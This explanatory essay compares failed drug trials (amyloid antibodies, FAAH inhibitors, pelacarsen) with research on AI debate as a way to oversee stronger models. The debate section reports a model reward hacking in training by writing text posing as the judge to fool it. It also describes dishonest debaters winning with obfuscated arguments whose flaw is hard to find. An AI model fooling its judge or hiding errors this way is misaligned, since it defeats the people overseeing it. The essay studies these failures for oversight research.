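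The amyloid hypothesis's defenders blamed some failures on inadequate dosing, and that explanation has held up fairly well. Evidence that too little tarenflurbil reached the brain existed before its phase 3 trial began, so the explanation wasn't invented after the trial failed. Defenders also objected that bapineuzumab had not cleared plaques, which implied that an antibody that did clear them might work. Lecanemab and donanemab later cleared plaques and modestly slowed cognitive decline. The six early failures were therefore weaker evidence against amyloid than their number suggests.

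Researchers also tested the complaint that the trials had enrolled the wrong patients. Scans suggested that about a quarter of the patients with mild disease in the bapineuzumab and solanezumab trials had no amyloid deposits, so a drug against amyloid could not have helped them. Solanezumab had also appeared to slow mental decline in patients with mild disease when researchers pooled its first two trials. A third trial, Expedition 3, therefore enrolled only people with mild disease and signs of amyloid in the brain. It failed too, so it was no longer reasonable to blame the choice of patients for solanezumab's failure.

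The complaint that treatment came too late is the hardest to test. Chmielewski argues that the antibodies' modest effects do not invalidate amyloid as a cause, because removing it after tau has spread and brain cells have died is unlikely to reverse the disease. This is plausible, and the A673T variant gives it some independent support. But defenders of the target can make the same argument after any failure. If treating people with early symptoms doesn't work, they can say that researchers should have treated people with plaques and no symptoms, and if that doesn't work either, that treatment should have started before there were any plaques.

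Karran and Hardy, to their credit, say what result would make them give up the amyloid hypothesis. They would consider it invalid if a drug prevented or significantly delayed amyloid deposits and just as many people developed dementia. Such a trial would be slow and expensive, but they have agreed in advance that this result would count against them. A supporter who explains away failed trials and won't name any such result is making an excuse.

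An explanation for a failed trial is also more credible when it rests on something besides the failure. The explanation for tarenflurbil rested on measured drug levels. For diranersen, the idea that 60 milligrams is the right dose so far rests mainly on the trial it is meant to explain. Biogen can make this a fair revision by testing that dose against placebo in phase 3 and accepting a clear failure as evidence against lowering tau in such patients. If the phase 3 trial fails and Biogen then says 40 milligrams would have worked, the revision will look much more like an excuse.

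The same standard has to apply to successes. Karran and Hardy wrote that solanezumab's apparent benefit in mild patients would, if confirmed, be extremely important evidence about the disease, even though the drug had not affected plaques. Anyone who would have counted a success in Expedition 3 as evidence for amyloid should count its failure as similarly strong evidence against it. Anyone who dismisses the failure because the drug engaged its target too weakly should also have been prepared to give a success little weight.

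Outside pressure to apply such standards is weak. *Unraveling the Gordian knot* points out that investigators look for the root cause of a major transport accident, but it isn't clear who would order a similar inquiry into failed Alzheimer's trials, or whether companies would release the data. Karran and Hardy add that the field's desperation for a treatment gives developers a powerful motive to keep programmes going.

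Supporters of the amyloid hypothesis have made some fair revisions to it, but each one has narrowed the claim. Researchers once hoped that lowering amyloid would stop the disease in people with dementia. The evidence now supports a slight slowing in people with early symptoms, and it is not yet known whether lowering amyloid can prevent the disease. Researchers can reasonably keep defending amyloid as a cause of Alzheimer's disease while expecting little more benefit from removing it in people who are already ill.

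Funding can also shift before anyone settles the argument. According to ADDF's *New Diranersen Data at CTAD Mark Continued Progress Toward Combination Therapies* (2026), nearly three-quarters of the 158 Alzheimer's drugs in clinical trials act on something other than amyloid or tau.

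## AI debate: null results followed by positive ones

In AI debate, two systems argue for opposite answers before a judge, who can be a person or a weaker model. The method is meant to let people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In the first experiments with written arguments, in 2022, debate did not help judges. In later experiments it often did help, but usually after researchers had changed the debaters, the task or the comparison.

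Supporters of amyloid drugs blamed some early failures on doses that were too low. In debate, the equivalent of a low dose is a debater who isn't skilled enough to find the flaw in a false answer. Lack of skill explains some of debate's failures but not all.

### The claim that lies are hard to defend

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then picks the agent who gave the most true and useful information. Only one agent can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. Developers would hold these debates during training, and afterwards they could ask one agent for its answer without a debate.

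Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of argument to a point that is easy to check, rather than compare every destination.

With perfect debaters, debate could let a judge settle much harder questions. Suppose Alice claims to know exactly how many primes are below a trillion. The judge can't count them, but can ask Alice how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one half is wrong too, and Bob, the opposing debater, says which. Alice splits that half again, and after about 40 splits they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. In complexity theory terms, a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time)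 checks could use debate to settle any problem in the class PSPACE, but could settle only problems in NP, which is probably a much smaller class, by checking one system's answer directly.

Real debaters aren't perfect, so the approach depends on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. They tested debate on images of handwritten digits, using a judge model that saw only six pixels of each image. The judge identified 59.4 per cent of the digits without debate and 88.9 per cent when two competing agents chose the pixels. But the agents could reveal only real pixels, which made lying unusually hard. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) listed as open questions whether the claim holds for statements that are hard to fact-check, and whether people can judge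 accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

### Two null results on reading comprehension

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used people as debaters. Fourteen professional writers read stories of about 5,000 words. For each question they argued for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, with up to three supporting quotations. Then 194 judges had 90 seconds with the story to choose between the two answers.

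About half the questions had wrong answers that were tempting by two different measures. On these, judges given only the story chose correctly 68.0 per cent of the time. Adding the quotations, which served as a positive control, raised this to 73.3 per cent, but adding the arguments as well gave 71.7 per cent. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions.

Neither writer in this experiment could reply to the other, so it did not test whether lies are easy to refute. Parrish and colleagues suspected that debate might need more turns, so in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), they had writers attack each of the original arguments. The 16 judges, who had done well in a pilot, had five minutes for each decision. They were right 74.8 per cent of the time without arguments and 72.2 per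 cent with arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Weak arguments are unlikely to explain the null result. Two people rated a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments out of ten, and the average was above seven, with higher scores for those that supported the right answer. The shortness of the debates is a more plausible explanation. In one example, a writer defending a false answer about bounty hunters called the opposing argument deceptive, and the debate ended before anyone could respond. Writers in the one-turn study also had a financial incentive to lie, since they earned 50 cents whenever a judge chose their wrong answer but only 10 cents when a judge chose their right one.

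The two studies are decent evidence that a short exchange of written arguments doesn't help readers who can consult the source. They are much weaker evidence about longer debates, or about judges who can't see the source.

### What the later studies changed

In 2023 Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judges, who had to rely on the debaters' statements and quotations. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were copies of GPT-4. This contrast suggests the debaters' skill mattered, much as a drug may work only at the higher of two doses. In 2024 Khan and colleagues also hid the text and got positive results with language models as debaters.

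These studies also used a different baseline. Parrish and colleagues had compared debate with no arguments, whereas the later studies compared it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and that many errors with human consultants arose because the consultants obscured the relevant evidence. It is easier for debate to outperform an adviser who is wrong half the time than to outperform having no adviser, so the positive results don't contradict the null ones.

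Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate helps less when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from finding evidence rather than from better judgement. This fits the earlier finding that quotations helped and arguments did not. In a 2024 study also led by Kenton, debate had weak effects or none on mathematics, coding and logic problems, where the judge could see everything relevant.

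A fairer rival to debate gives the judge two separate one-sided cases, one for each answer, without letting the advocates respond to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) included this "double consultancy":

| Judge's accuracy | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
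| Single consultancy | 73.5% | 56.7% |

Most of debate's lead over a single consultant came from judges hearing both sides. Letting the two sides answer each other added 3.7 points on hard questions and almost nothing on easy ones. Judges were also about as accurate after one turn of debate as after two. These results suggest that refutation was not the main reason debate worked.

The best result for the premise comes from a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, in which Michael reported that debate was the only method tested where stronger debaters significantly improved the judge's accuracy. If lies were easier to defend than to refute, making both debaters more skilled should have made the judge less accurate. The finding resembles a drug trial in which a higher dose works better, a result Biogen hoped for from diranersen but did not get.

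### Checking whether the critic knows more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues came closer to measuring the dose. A proposer solves a programming or logic problem, a critic assesses whether the solution is right, and a weaker judge reads both and gives a verdict. They compared this with a proposer that defended its own solution without a critic, so no model had to argue for an answer it had judged false. They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

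| Task | Debater and judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 |
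| Logic | Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 |

A critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairs where it didn't help, critic and judge were about equally good at this. Those judges also checked solutions much less often once they had a critic's opinion, and tended to summarise its objections instead of testing them. A debater's general advantage over the judge does not explain the pattern, because the first two pairs have almost the same gap in problem-solving but a critic helped only the first.

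The critic's accuracy can serve as an engagement check, because researchers can measure it without knowing whether debate helped. A critic that is no better than the judge at identifying wrong solutions has nothing to contribute. The two null results are therefore like trials of a drug that barely reached its target. But with only five pairs, the pattern could be partly due to chance, and the three pairs that benefited were also the most capable overall.

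A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. This supports having someone look for errors more strongly than it supports the idea that a long debate between two sides reveals the truth.

### Strong debaters, weak judges

Not all the failures were due to poor debaters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a far more capable model than GPT-4, argued about little-known developments in science and technology. The 507 human judges, recruited online, were not experts in these subjects.

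In the main debate group, 41.3 per cent of people chose the right answer before the debate and 57.6 per cent did afterwards (*P* = 0.028). With a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is a viable way for people to oversee AI. The direction is encouraging, but the debate group started unusually low, so part of its rise may be a return to the average. Its final score was not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. With roughly a hundred people in each group, the nine-point gap between debate and consultancy afterwards could easily be due to chance. Combining the judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy after debate to 65.3 per cent.

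AI judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. The debaters were the same, so the differences must come from the judges.

Whether the premise is true may therefore depend on the judge, because a lie is easy to refute only if the judge can follow the refutation. As with an invalidated target, researchers who claim to have refuted the premise should say which judges and kinds of question their claim covers.

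### Training models with debate

Most of these experiments tested whether debate helps a judge. The main purpose of debate is to train AI systems, and training is harder on the judge because a model can learn whatever tricks win. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested debate in training with mathematics problems whose answers they knew but kept out of the training. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (the RLAIF of their title), one model rewards another's answers when it judges them correct. In this experiment, the judge was weaker than the model being trained.

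Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge by writing comments as if it were the judge. By 60 per cent of the way through training, almost every answer contained such comments. The model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the team also trained the model to criticise its own solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent with the critic, 72.6 per cent without it and 77.3 per cent for a model rewarded directly for correct answers, so debate recovered about 45 per cent of the gap. More importantly, accuracy held up as training continued, which helps because a developer working on problems with no known answers couldn't tell when to stop.

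The critic needed a word limit, however. In early experiments without one, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, presumably including many against correct solutions. A limit of 150 words or fewer stopped this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably result in players fooling the judge unless developers restrict them. The critic's victories show that attacking a true answer can be easier than recognising it as true, but they don't fully refute the premise, because the solver couldn't reply in the main format.

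Another of the team's experiments is harder to explain away. They rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whether the solution was right or wrong, and the critic improved only slowly. The same model could learn to classify solutions accurately when it acted as the judge, so its difficulty was apparently in persuading the weaker judge. The team suspects that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from.

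In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used a substitute for training that takes less compute, sampling many solutions and critiques and favouring those that did best with the judge. Adding a critic generally made the chosen solutions more accurate, but selecting the most effective critiques didn't measurably improve accuracy further. A round of rebuttal lowered accuracy on formal mathematical proofs. The main experiments covered only 28 questions, and the group says it can't rule out a benefit from better critics under stronger optimisation.

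### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

More skill could also make matters worse by letting debaters build arguments that nobody can refute. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* (2020), after testing debate with human debaters and judges. They had repeatedly changed the rules to stop dishonest tactics, but a dishonest debater could still often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this an obfuscated argument and had no fix for it.

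Suppose a dishonest debater defends a false conclusion with a chain of 200 steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but not which step is wrong. If she challenges a step at random, she has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the error. Otherwise the judge finds the step sound and sides with the dishonest debater. The judge also can't accept the complaint that there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument.

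For arguments of this kind, lying is easier than refuting a lie. This finding is much stronger evidence against the premise than the reading-comprehension results, because the honest debaters were competent and the rules gave them every chance to reply.

One response is to make debaters write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest side can always win with a manageable amount of computing. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the full argument may be impossibly long, even for an AI.

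*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different game. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true, but doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the 200-step example, the estimator can give every step a probability of 0.995. If the prover doesn't know where the error is either, she can't reliably point to a wrong probability, and her argument fails.

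Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computing. An honest prover can also win, but only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. A sound argument with 200 essential steps is not stable. If the probability of each step drops slightly, from 1 to 0.995, and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold drops to about 37 per cent. The protocol would reject this argument even though it is correct. They accept this because wrongly rejecting an argument is safer than wrongly accepting one.

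An earlier version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, an error that three of the authors later found and fixed. The proof assumes that the problem breaks down into steps that people can judge. It describes what happens once both players have settled on good strategies, so it doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried without success to train language models with between 1 and 8 billion weights to play this game. The provers often split a claim into parts that had little to do with it. In a sample transcript, the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 throughout, even though it had access to the passage. Measurements of the smallest prover showed that training had barely changed its behaviour.

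Guan and Hou correctly say their result doesn't refute prover-estimator debate. They also say the failure is structural and not a matter of scale, but their experiments can't establish that. Models that can't divide a claim into relevant parts aren't really carrying out the debate, so the experiment provides as little evidence about prover-estimator debate as tarenflurbil's trials did about amyloid.

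### What would count against the premise

A fair test would need an honest debater who demonstrably knows what is wrong with the false answer and an equally skilled dishonest one. Developers train most current models to be truthful, so debate might succeed only because the dishonest debater lied badly. Both debaters would also need enough turns to answer each other, and the judge would have to check their claims. If judges still did no better than they would alone, and did worse as both debaters improved, the premise would be false for that kind of judge and question.

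One protocol's failure isn't enough to reject debate as a technique, because that protocol's rules may be at fault. Obfuscated arguments defeated the earlier form of debate, but prover-estimator debate may resist them. The evidence against debate would be stronger if dishonest debaters also won under protocols with quite different weaknesses.

Supporters of debate have been fairly open about the uncertainty. Irving and colleagues proposed experiments to test their claim, and Arcadia Alignment says that if debate training can't help on tasks with checkable answers, it almost certainly won't help on vaguer ones. Debate has passed this test at least once, in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics result. But that is little evidence that it will help with questions of value or judgement, where Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive falsehoods to be harder to recognise.

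Elasky and colleagues offer the most useful basis for a firmer commitment. They suggest checking before deployment whether the critic spots errors better than the judge and whether the judge will verify the critic's claims. If supporters of debate ran that check before an experiment and predicted success, they could not blame a failure on weak debaters afterwards. No supporter seems to have said, as Karran and Hardy did for amyloid, that such a failure would make them give up the premise.

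## PF-04457845 and pelacarsen: drugs that hit the target and did not help

PF-04457845, a Pfizer painkiller candidate, almost completely blocked the enzyme it was built to block, and pelacarsen, a Novartis heart drug, cut the amount of its target in the blood by 78 per cent. Neither helped patients in trials. Because both drugs acted on their targets as intended, these failures count against the targets, but only for the kind of patient and treatment that each trial covered. Similarly, researchers who check their debaters' skill before an experiment can't blame a bad result on weak debaters.

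### PF-04457845 and the value of naproxen

Fatty acid amide hydrolase (FAAH) is an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a signalling molecule made by the body. Anandamide acts on the CB1 receptor, as does the main active substance in cannabis. Blocking FAAH should make anandamide build up and dull pain, and FAAH inhibitors did reduce pain in animals.

Pfizer gave PF-04457845 to patients with osteoarthritis in a trial that Huggins and colleagues published in 2012. The drug blocked FAAH almost completely and raised levels of anandamide and related molecules as expected, but it relieved pain no better than placebo. Naproxen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller included as a positive control, did relieve pain.

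Without naproxen, Pfizer would have had trouble interpreting the result. Patients in pain trials rate their own pain, and many improve on placebo, so a trial can easily miss a drug that works. As the earlier worked example showed, a failure in such a trial counts for much less against the target. Naproxen's success is a reason to think that Pfizer's trial could detect a drug that works.

The trial could detect naproxen's benefit, but it might have missed a smaller one from blocking FAAH. The measurements also came from blood, so they don't show directly how thoroughly the drug blocked the enzyme in the nervous system. These doubts are reasonable, but much narrower than those about iniparib or tarenflurbil.

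The animal results were probably the weak part of the case for FAAH. Taneja, Della Pasqua and Danhof (2017) report in *Challenges in translational drug research in neuropathic and inflammatory pain* that FAAH inhibitors did not reproduce their animal results in people. They blame the standard experiments, in which researchers apply something painful to an animal and see whether a drug changes its reaction. That reaction involves different mechanisms from a patient's chronic pain, so false positives are common. Aprepitant, which blocks a different target, also worked in animals and then failed in clinical studies.

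Taneja and colleagues also argue that chronic pain can change the nervous system permanently, so that treatment comes too late. Naproxen worked in Pfizer's patients, which partly answers this argument by showing that their pain was still treatable. But naproxen reduces inflammation, so its success doesn't show that raising anandamide could still have helped them.

### A death that said little about FAAH

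In a 2016 trial of BIA 10-2474, another FAAH inhibitor, one healthy volunteer died, and Taneja and colleagues report that five others had serious adverse events. Researchers have linked the harm to off-target effects, and PF-04457845 had blocked FAAH almost completely without causing anything similar. The death was therefore strong evidence against the compound but weak evidence against FAAH as a target. It was not evidence about whether blocking FAAH relieves pain, because the volunteers were healthy.

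The investigators had raised the dose mainly according to visible side effects, without relying on measurements of target engagement. This is risky because once a drug has nearly saturated its target, a higher dose mostly adds off-target effects. Under the simple binding formula, if a drug occupies 90 per cent of its target, a tenfold higher concentration raises that only to 99 per cent. For a protein that the drug binds 1,000 times less tightly, the same increase raises occupancy from 0.9 to 8 per cent.

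### When a failure counts against the target

The drug cases so far suggest four conditions for treating a failed trial as evidence against a target:

1. The drug changed the target in patients by an amount that should have mattered. Iniparib and tarenflurbil did not.
2. The trial could have detected a worthwhile benefit.
3. No separate harm could have cancelled the benefit, as torcetrapib's toxicity might have done.
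4. The patients had the problem that the hypothesis was about. Some patients in the early amyloid trials did not.

We can still learn something from a failure that meets all but one of the conditions, as we did from the evacetrapib trial. Pelacarsen is a useful test case because its trial met the first three conditions unusually well, and people have since argued mostly about the fourth.

### Why researchers expected lowering Lp(a) to work

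Lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), is an LDL-like particle with an extra protein attached. Ionis, which discovered pelacarsen, says that a person's level is about 90 per cent genetically determined. Diet, exercise and statins hardly change it. According to the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON Trial* (2026), about one person in five has a high level. A level of 125 nanomoles per litre (nmol/L) is associated with about 1.4 times the long-term risk of a heart attack or stroke, and 250 nmol/L with at least twice the risk.

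The evidence that Lp(a) causes this extra risk is mostly genetic. Chance largely determines who inherits variants that raise Lp(a), and people with these variants have more heart disease. Exercise and diet cannot easily explain this, though they might explain the link between high HDL and healthy hearts. Lp(a) therefore had the kind of genetic support that more than doubles a drug programme's average chance of success.

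Steven Nissen of the Cleveland Clinic, who presented the trial's results, said that "everybody in the world, me included" had expected the drug to work, according to The Straits Times' *Trial failures of Novartis, Novo Nordisk heart drugs leave experts guessing*. This was a slight exaggeration, since an editorial by Daniel Rader, quoted in ACC's *ALPACA* (2025), called the benefit of lowering Lp(a) one of the biggest open questions in cardiovascular medicine.

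### The Lp(a)HORIZON trial

Pelacarsen, like diranersen, is a short synthetic strand of genetic material. It reduces the body's production of Lp(a). The Lp(a)HORIZON trial enrolled 8,323 patients who already had cardiovascular disease and whose Lp(a) was at least 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Doctors first brought patients' other risk factors, such as LDL cholesterol and blood pressure, into line with guidelines where necessary. Patients then received a monthly injection of pelacarsen or placebo.

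Novartis announced in September 2026 that the pelacarsen trial had failed, and Nissen presented the details on 7 November. *Pelacarsen and Cardiovascular Outcomes in Patients with High Lipoprotein(a)* (Cho, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) reports a median follow-up of 4.7 years. The researchers counted cardiovascular deaths, non-fatal heart attacks and strokes, and urgent procedures to reopen coronary arteries.

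| | Pelacarsen | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,157 | 4,165 |
| Median Lp(a) after 12 months | 64.4 nmol/L | 233.4 nmol/L |
| Patients with a major cardiovascular event | 12.3% | 12.1% |
| Patients with a serious adverse event | 37.3% | 41.1% |

The group sizes, Lp(a) levels and adverse events come from HealthDay's *AHA* (2026), a report on the paper. The hazard ratio for a major event was 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.90–1.15, *P* = 0.76). Among patients who started with an Lp(a) level of at least 90 mg/dL, the ratio was 1.00 (0.87–1.15). Deaths from any cause did not change either.

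Mean Lp(a) fell by 78 per cent, so pelacarsen clearly engaged its target. It is harder to establish whether the drug lowered Lp(a) enough, but researchers had published estimates of the reduction needed. Earlier modelling cited by epocrates (2026), a medical reference service, suggested that lowering Lp(a) by about 50 mg/dL (range 27 to 138) for five years might prevent a fifth of events. In *What’s on the HORIZON with Lp(a)*, a talk given three months before the trial's failure became public, cardiologist Michael Blaha (2026) put the necessary reduction at 66 to 90 mg/dL. The difference between the two groups was 169 nmol/L, or roughly 75 mg/dL, which should have been enough by most of these estimates.

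The trial had no positive control, and couldn't have had a direct one, because no drug has ever been shown to prevent heart attacks by lowering Lp(a). Its size is a partial substitute. Blaha reports that the investigators planned to continue until 993 patients had had an event, and the published percentages imply about 1,015. With two equal groups, the standard error of the logarithm of the hazard ratio is roughly

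2 / √(number of events) = 2 / √1,015 ≈ 0.063.

This gives almost exactly the published interval, which rules out a reduction of much more than 10 per cent.

### Could the patients who stopped explain the result?

In the pelacarsen trial, 35.1 per cent of patients on the drug and 18.3 per cent on placebo stopped their injections early, according to BioSpace's *Details from Novartis’ failed cardiovascular trial offer ‘little silver lining’ for rivals* (2026). Analysts at the investment bank William Blair called this a major caveat.

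If uninterrupted treatment prevents 20 per cent of events, and the patients who stopped early did so halfway through on average, the pelacarsen group would have received about 82 per cent of the planned treatment and had perhaps 16 per cent fewer events than the placebo group. A measured hazard ratio of 1.02 is more than a hundred times as likely if the drug does nothing as if it has an effect of that size. A team that had put the probability of this benefit at 0.70, and of no benefit at 0.30, should lower the first figure to about 0.02. That is a much larger drop than in the earlier worked example, which used only the fact that a trial had failed and not how close it had come to succeeding.

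The same calculation does not rule out a small benefit. If the drug actually reduced events by 5 per cent, the result would be about half as likely as if it had no effect. But few patients or insurers would want a monthly injection that prevented one event in twenty.

In a separate set of published analyses, Cho and colleagues reported that 11 per cent of patients who took pelacarsen without interruption had a major event, compared with 10.1 per cent of the corresponding placebo patients. Patients whose Lp(a) fell more than average in the first three months did no better either. These comparisons are less reliable than the main one, because patients who keep taking a drug differ from those who stop. Still, if the injections worked and interruptions had hidden the benefit, one would expect these patients to show some of it.

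BioSpace reports one comparison from these analyses that appears to favour pelacarsen, with 380 events (9.1 per cent) on pelacarsen and 434 (10.4 per cent) on placebo. It calls this a subgroup analysis, but the percentages match the full number of patients in each group. The researchers may have counted only events that happened while patients were still on treatment. If so, the pelacarsen count would be lower partly because patients on pelacarsen stopped treatment sooner, which left less time to count events.

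### Wrong target or wrong patients?

Kausik Ray, a professor at Imperial College London who has led several trials of lipid-lowering drugs, still thinks Lp(a) causes heart disease. But he told Campbell (2026), in *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*, that the trial had changed his mind about whether lowering Lp(a) would prevent heart attacks. He now thinks that probably depends on the circumstances. The drug might work in people who have not yet had a heart attack, who have even higher Lp(a), or whose other risk factors are uncontrolled, or it might work only after longer treatment.

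Ray suggests that Lp(a) may make arterial plaque less stable, whereas LDL increases the amount of plaque. This could explain why lowering Lp(a) adds nothing in patients whose plaque is already under control. But if Lp(a) mainly affects stability, lowering it should help fairly quickly, as Ray suggests it might in people without established disease, which makes his other suggestion, that patients may need much longer treatment, less convincing. People with high Lp(a) also have more cardiovascular events even when statins have brought their LDL very low, so other treatment doesn't remove the risk associated with Lp(a).

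On a less favourable reading, the trial weakens the target hypothesis itself. HealthDay's *Cardiologists expected this new drug to prevent heart attacks* (2026) reports that cardiologists called the failure a reminder that a marker of disease is not always a cause. Genetic evidence sets Lp(a) apart from an ordinary marker, but such evidence can mislead researchers about which effect of a gene matters, as it did with CETP and HDL. The variants that raise Lp(a) often also make its particles smaller, and pelacarsen reduces the number of particles without changing their inherited size.

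These two readings are more compatible than they seem. "Lp(a) causes heart disease" and "lowering Lp(a) helps people who already have heart disease" are separate claims, and the trial directly tested only the second. The result is strong evidence against that claim. It is also weaker evidence against the first, because removing a cause that is still doing damage should help.

Several of the people defending Lp(a) as a target have a stake in it. Nissen, who still considers the case against Lp(a) strong, according to The Straits Times, leads the trial of a rival drug, lepodisiran. But he told CNN that pelacarsen "wasn't a near miss." CNN's *Experimental drug fails to reduce heart risks despite lowering harmful cholesterol* also reports that Novartis has decided to abandon the drug.

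### Why a lifetime of low Lp(a) differs from five years of treatment

A person who inherits low Lp(a) has it from birth. Suppose, for illustration, that arterial damage is proportional to the Lp(a) level multiplied by the years spent at that level. Someone with a level of 236 nmol/L, the median at the start of the trial, would accumulate 16,520 units by age 70. If a drug lowered the level to 64 from age 65, the total would be 15,660, or 5 per cent less. Someone born with a level of 64 would accumulate 4,480, or 73 per cent less. A large genetic effect is therefore compatible with a very small effect of late treatment.

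Genetic studies also often compare people's risk of developing heart disease, whereas every patient in Lp(a)HORIZON already had it. A process that starts a disease may not drive its later stages, and even if it does, the damage may be irreversible. The amyloid antibodies had the same problem.

This argument is not enough on its own, because LDL also damages arteries over decades, yet lowering it late in life does help. Ray gives the usual figure of a 22 per cent reduction in events for every 38 mg/dL drop in LDL. Anyone who says that pelacarsen came too late therefore has to explain why late treatment works for LDL but not for Lp(a). Ray's idea about plaque stability is a possible explanation, but it has little evidence so far.

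Novo Nordisk's ziltivekimab, presented at the same meeting, got the same defence. It lowered inflammation in a trial of 6,300 patients with heart disease, advanced kidney disease and inflammation, but did not reduce deaths, heart attacks or strokes. The Straits Times reports that Paul Ridker, who presented the trial, raised the possibility that the patients' disease was too advanced to respond. As with the amyloid antibodies, this explanation would be much more convincing if researchers could say in advance which patients have disease at an early enough stage to respond.

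### The trials that could settle it

Two other drugs lower Lp(a) more than pelacarsen does. Amgen's olpasiran has reduced it by more than 97 per cent, according to BioSpace's *Novartis’ cholesterol-lowering medicine fails Phase 3, clouding Lp(a) horizons*. Eli Lilly's lepodisiran reduced it by 93.9 per cent over about four months after a single dose, according to Cleveland Clinic's *Lepodisiran’s Large, Durable Lp(a) Reductions in Phase 2 Trial*. The main results of OCEAN(a), the outcome trial of olpasiran, are due in early 2028, and the first results of ACCLAIM-Lp(a), the outcome trial of lepodisiran, are due in March 2029.

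A larger reduction alone is unlikely to produce the benefit the hypothesis predicts. From 236 nmol/L, a 78 per cent reduction removes 184 nmol/L and a 95 per cent reduction removes 224. It would be odd if the first 184 did nothing and the next 40 prevented many heart attacks. Pelacarsen already brought the median level well below 125 nmol/L, the level at which the American Heart Association describes the risk as raised.

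The better reason for hope is that the Amgen and Lilly trials, according to Nissen, include more people who have never had a heart attack or stroke. But if either drug succeeds, the reason could be its greater potency or the different patients. To tell which, the investigators would need to report separate results for people with and without an earlier heart attack or stroke. A benefit only in people without one would support Ray's view about timing. A similar benefit in both groups would suggest that pelacarsen was too weak after all, or had some unrecognised fault.

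If both drugs fail in both groups, it will be very hard to defend Lp(a) as a target for adults. Donald Lloyd-Jones, a cardiologist at Boston University, said he would not recommend abandoning the target until there is a lot more data from different kinds of patients. That is sensible for now, but he did not say how much data would be enough.

After pelacarsen failed, the investment bank Leerink Partners cut its estimate of olpasiran's chance of success from 50 to 20 per cent. It kept the estimate above zero because, it said, olpasiran has a different structure and lowers lipoprotein(a) further. By Bayes' rule, Leerink treated pelacarsen's failure as four times as likely if olpasiran is going to fail as if it is going to succeed. That seems about right for a different drug in somewhat different patients.

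### What has been invalidated, and for whom

The pelacarsen results support the conclusion that lowering Lp(a) by about 78 per cent for nearly five years does not prevent a worthwhile share of major cardiovascular events in adults who already have cardiovascular disease and whose other risk factors are well treated. Calling Lp(a) an invalidated target is too broad. Similarly, the PF-04457845 results support the conclusion that blocking the enzyme FAAH does not relieve osteoarthritis pain in patients like those in Pfizer's trial. That conclusion doesn't cover anxiety, or nerve pain treated soon after an injury.

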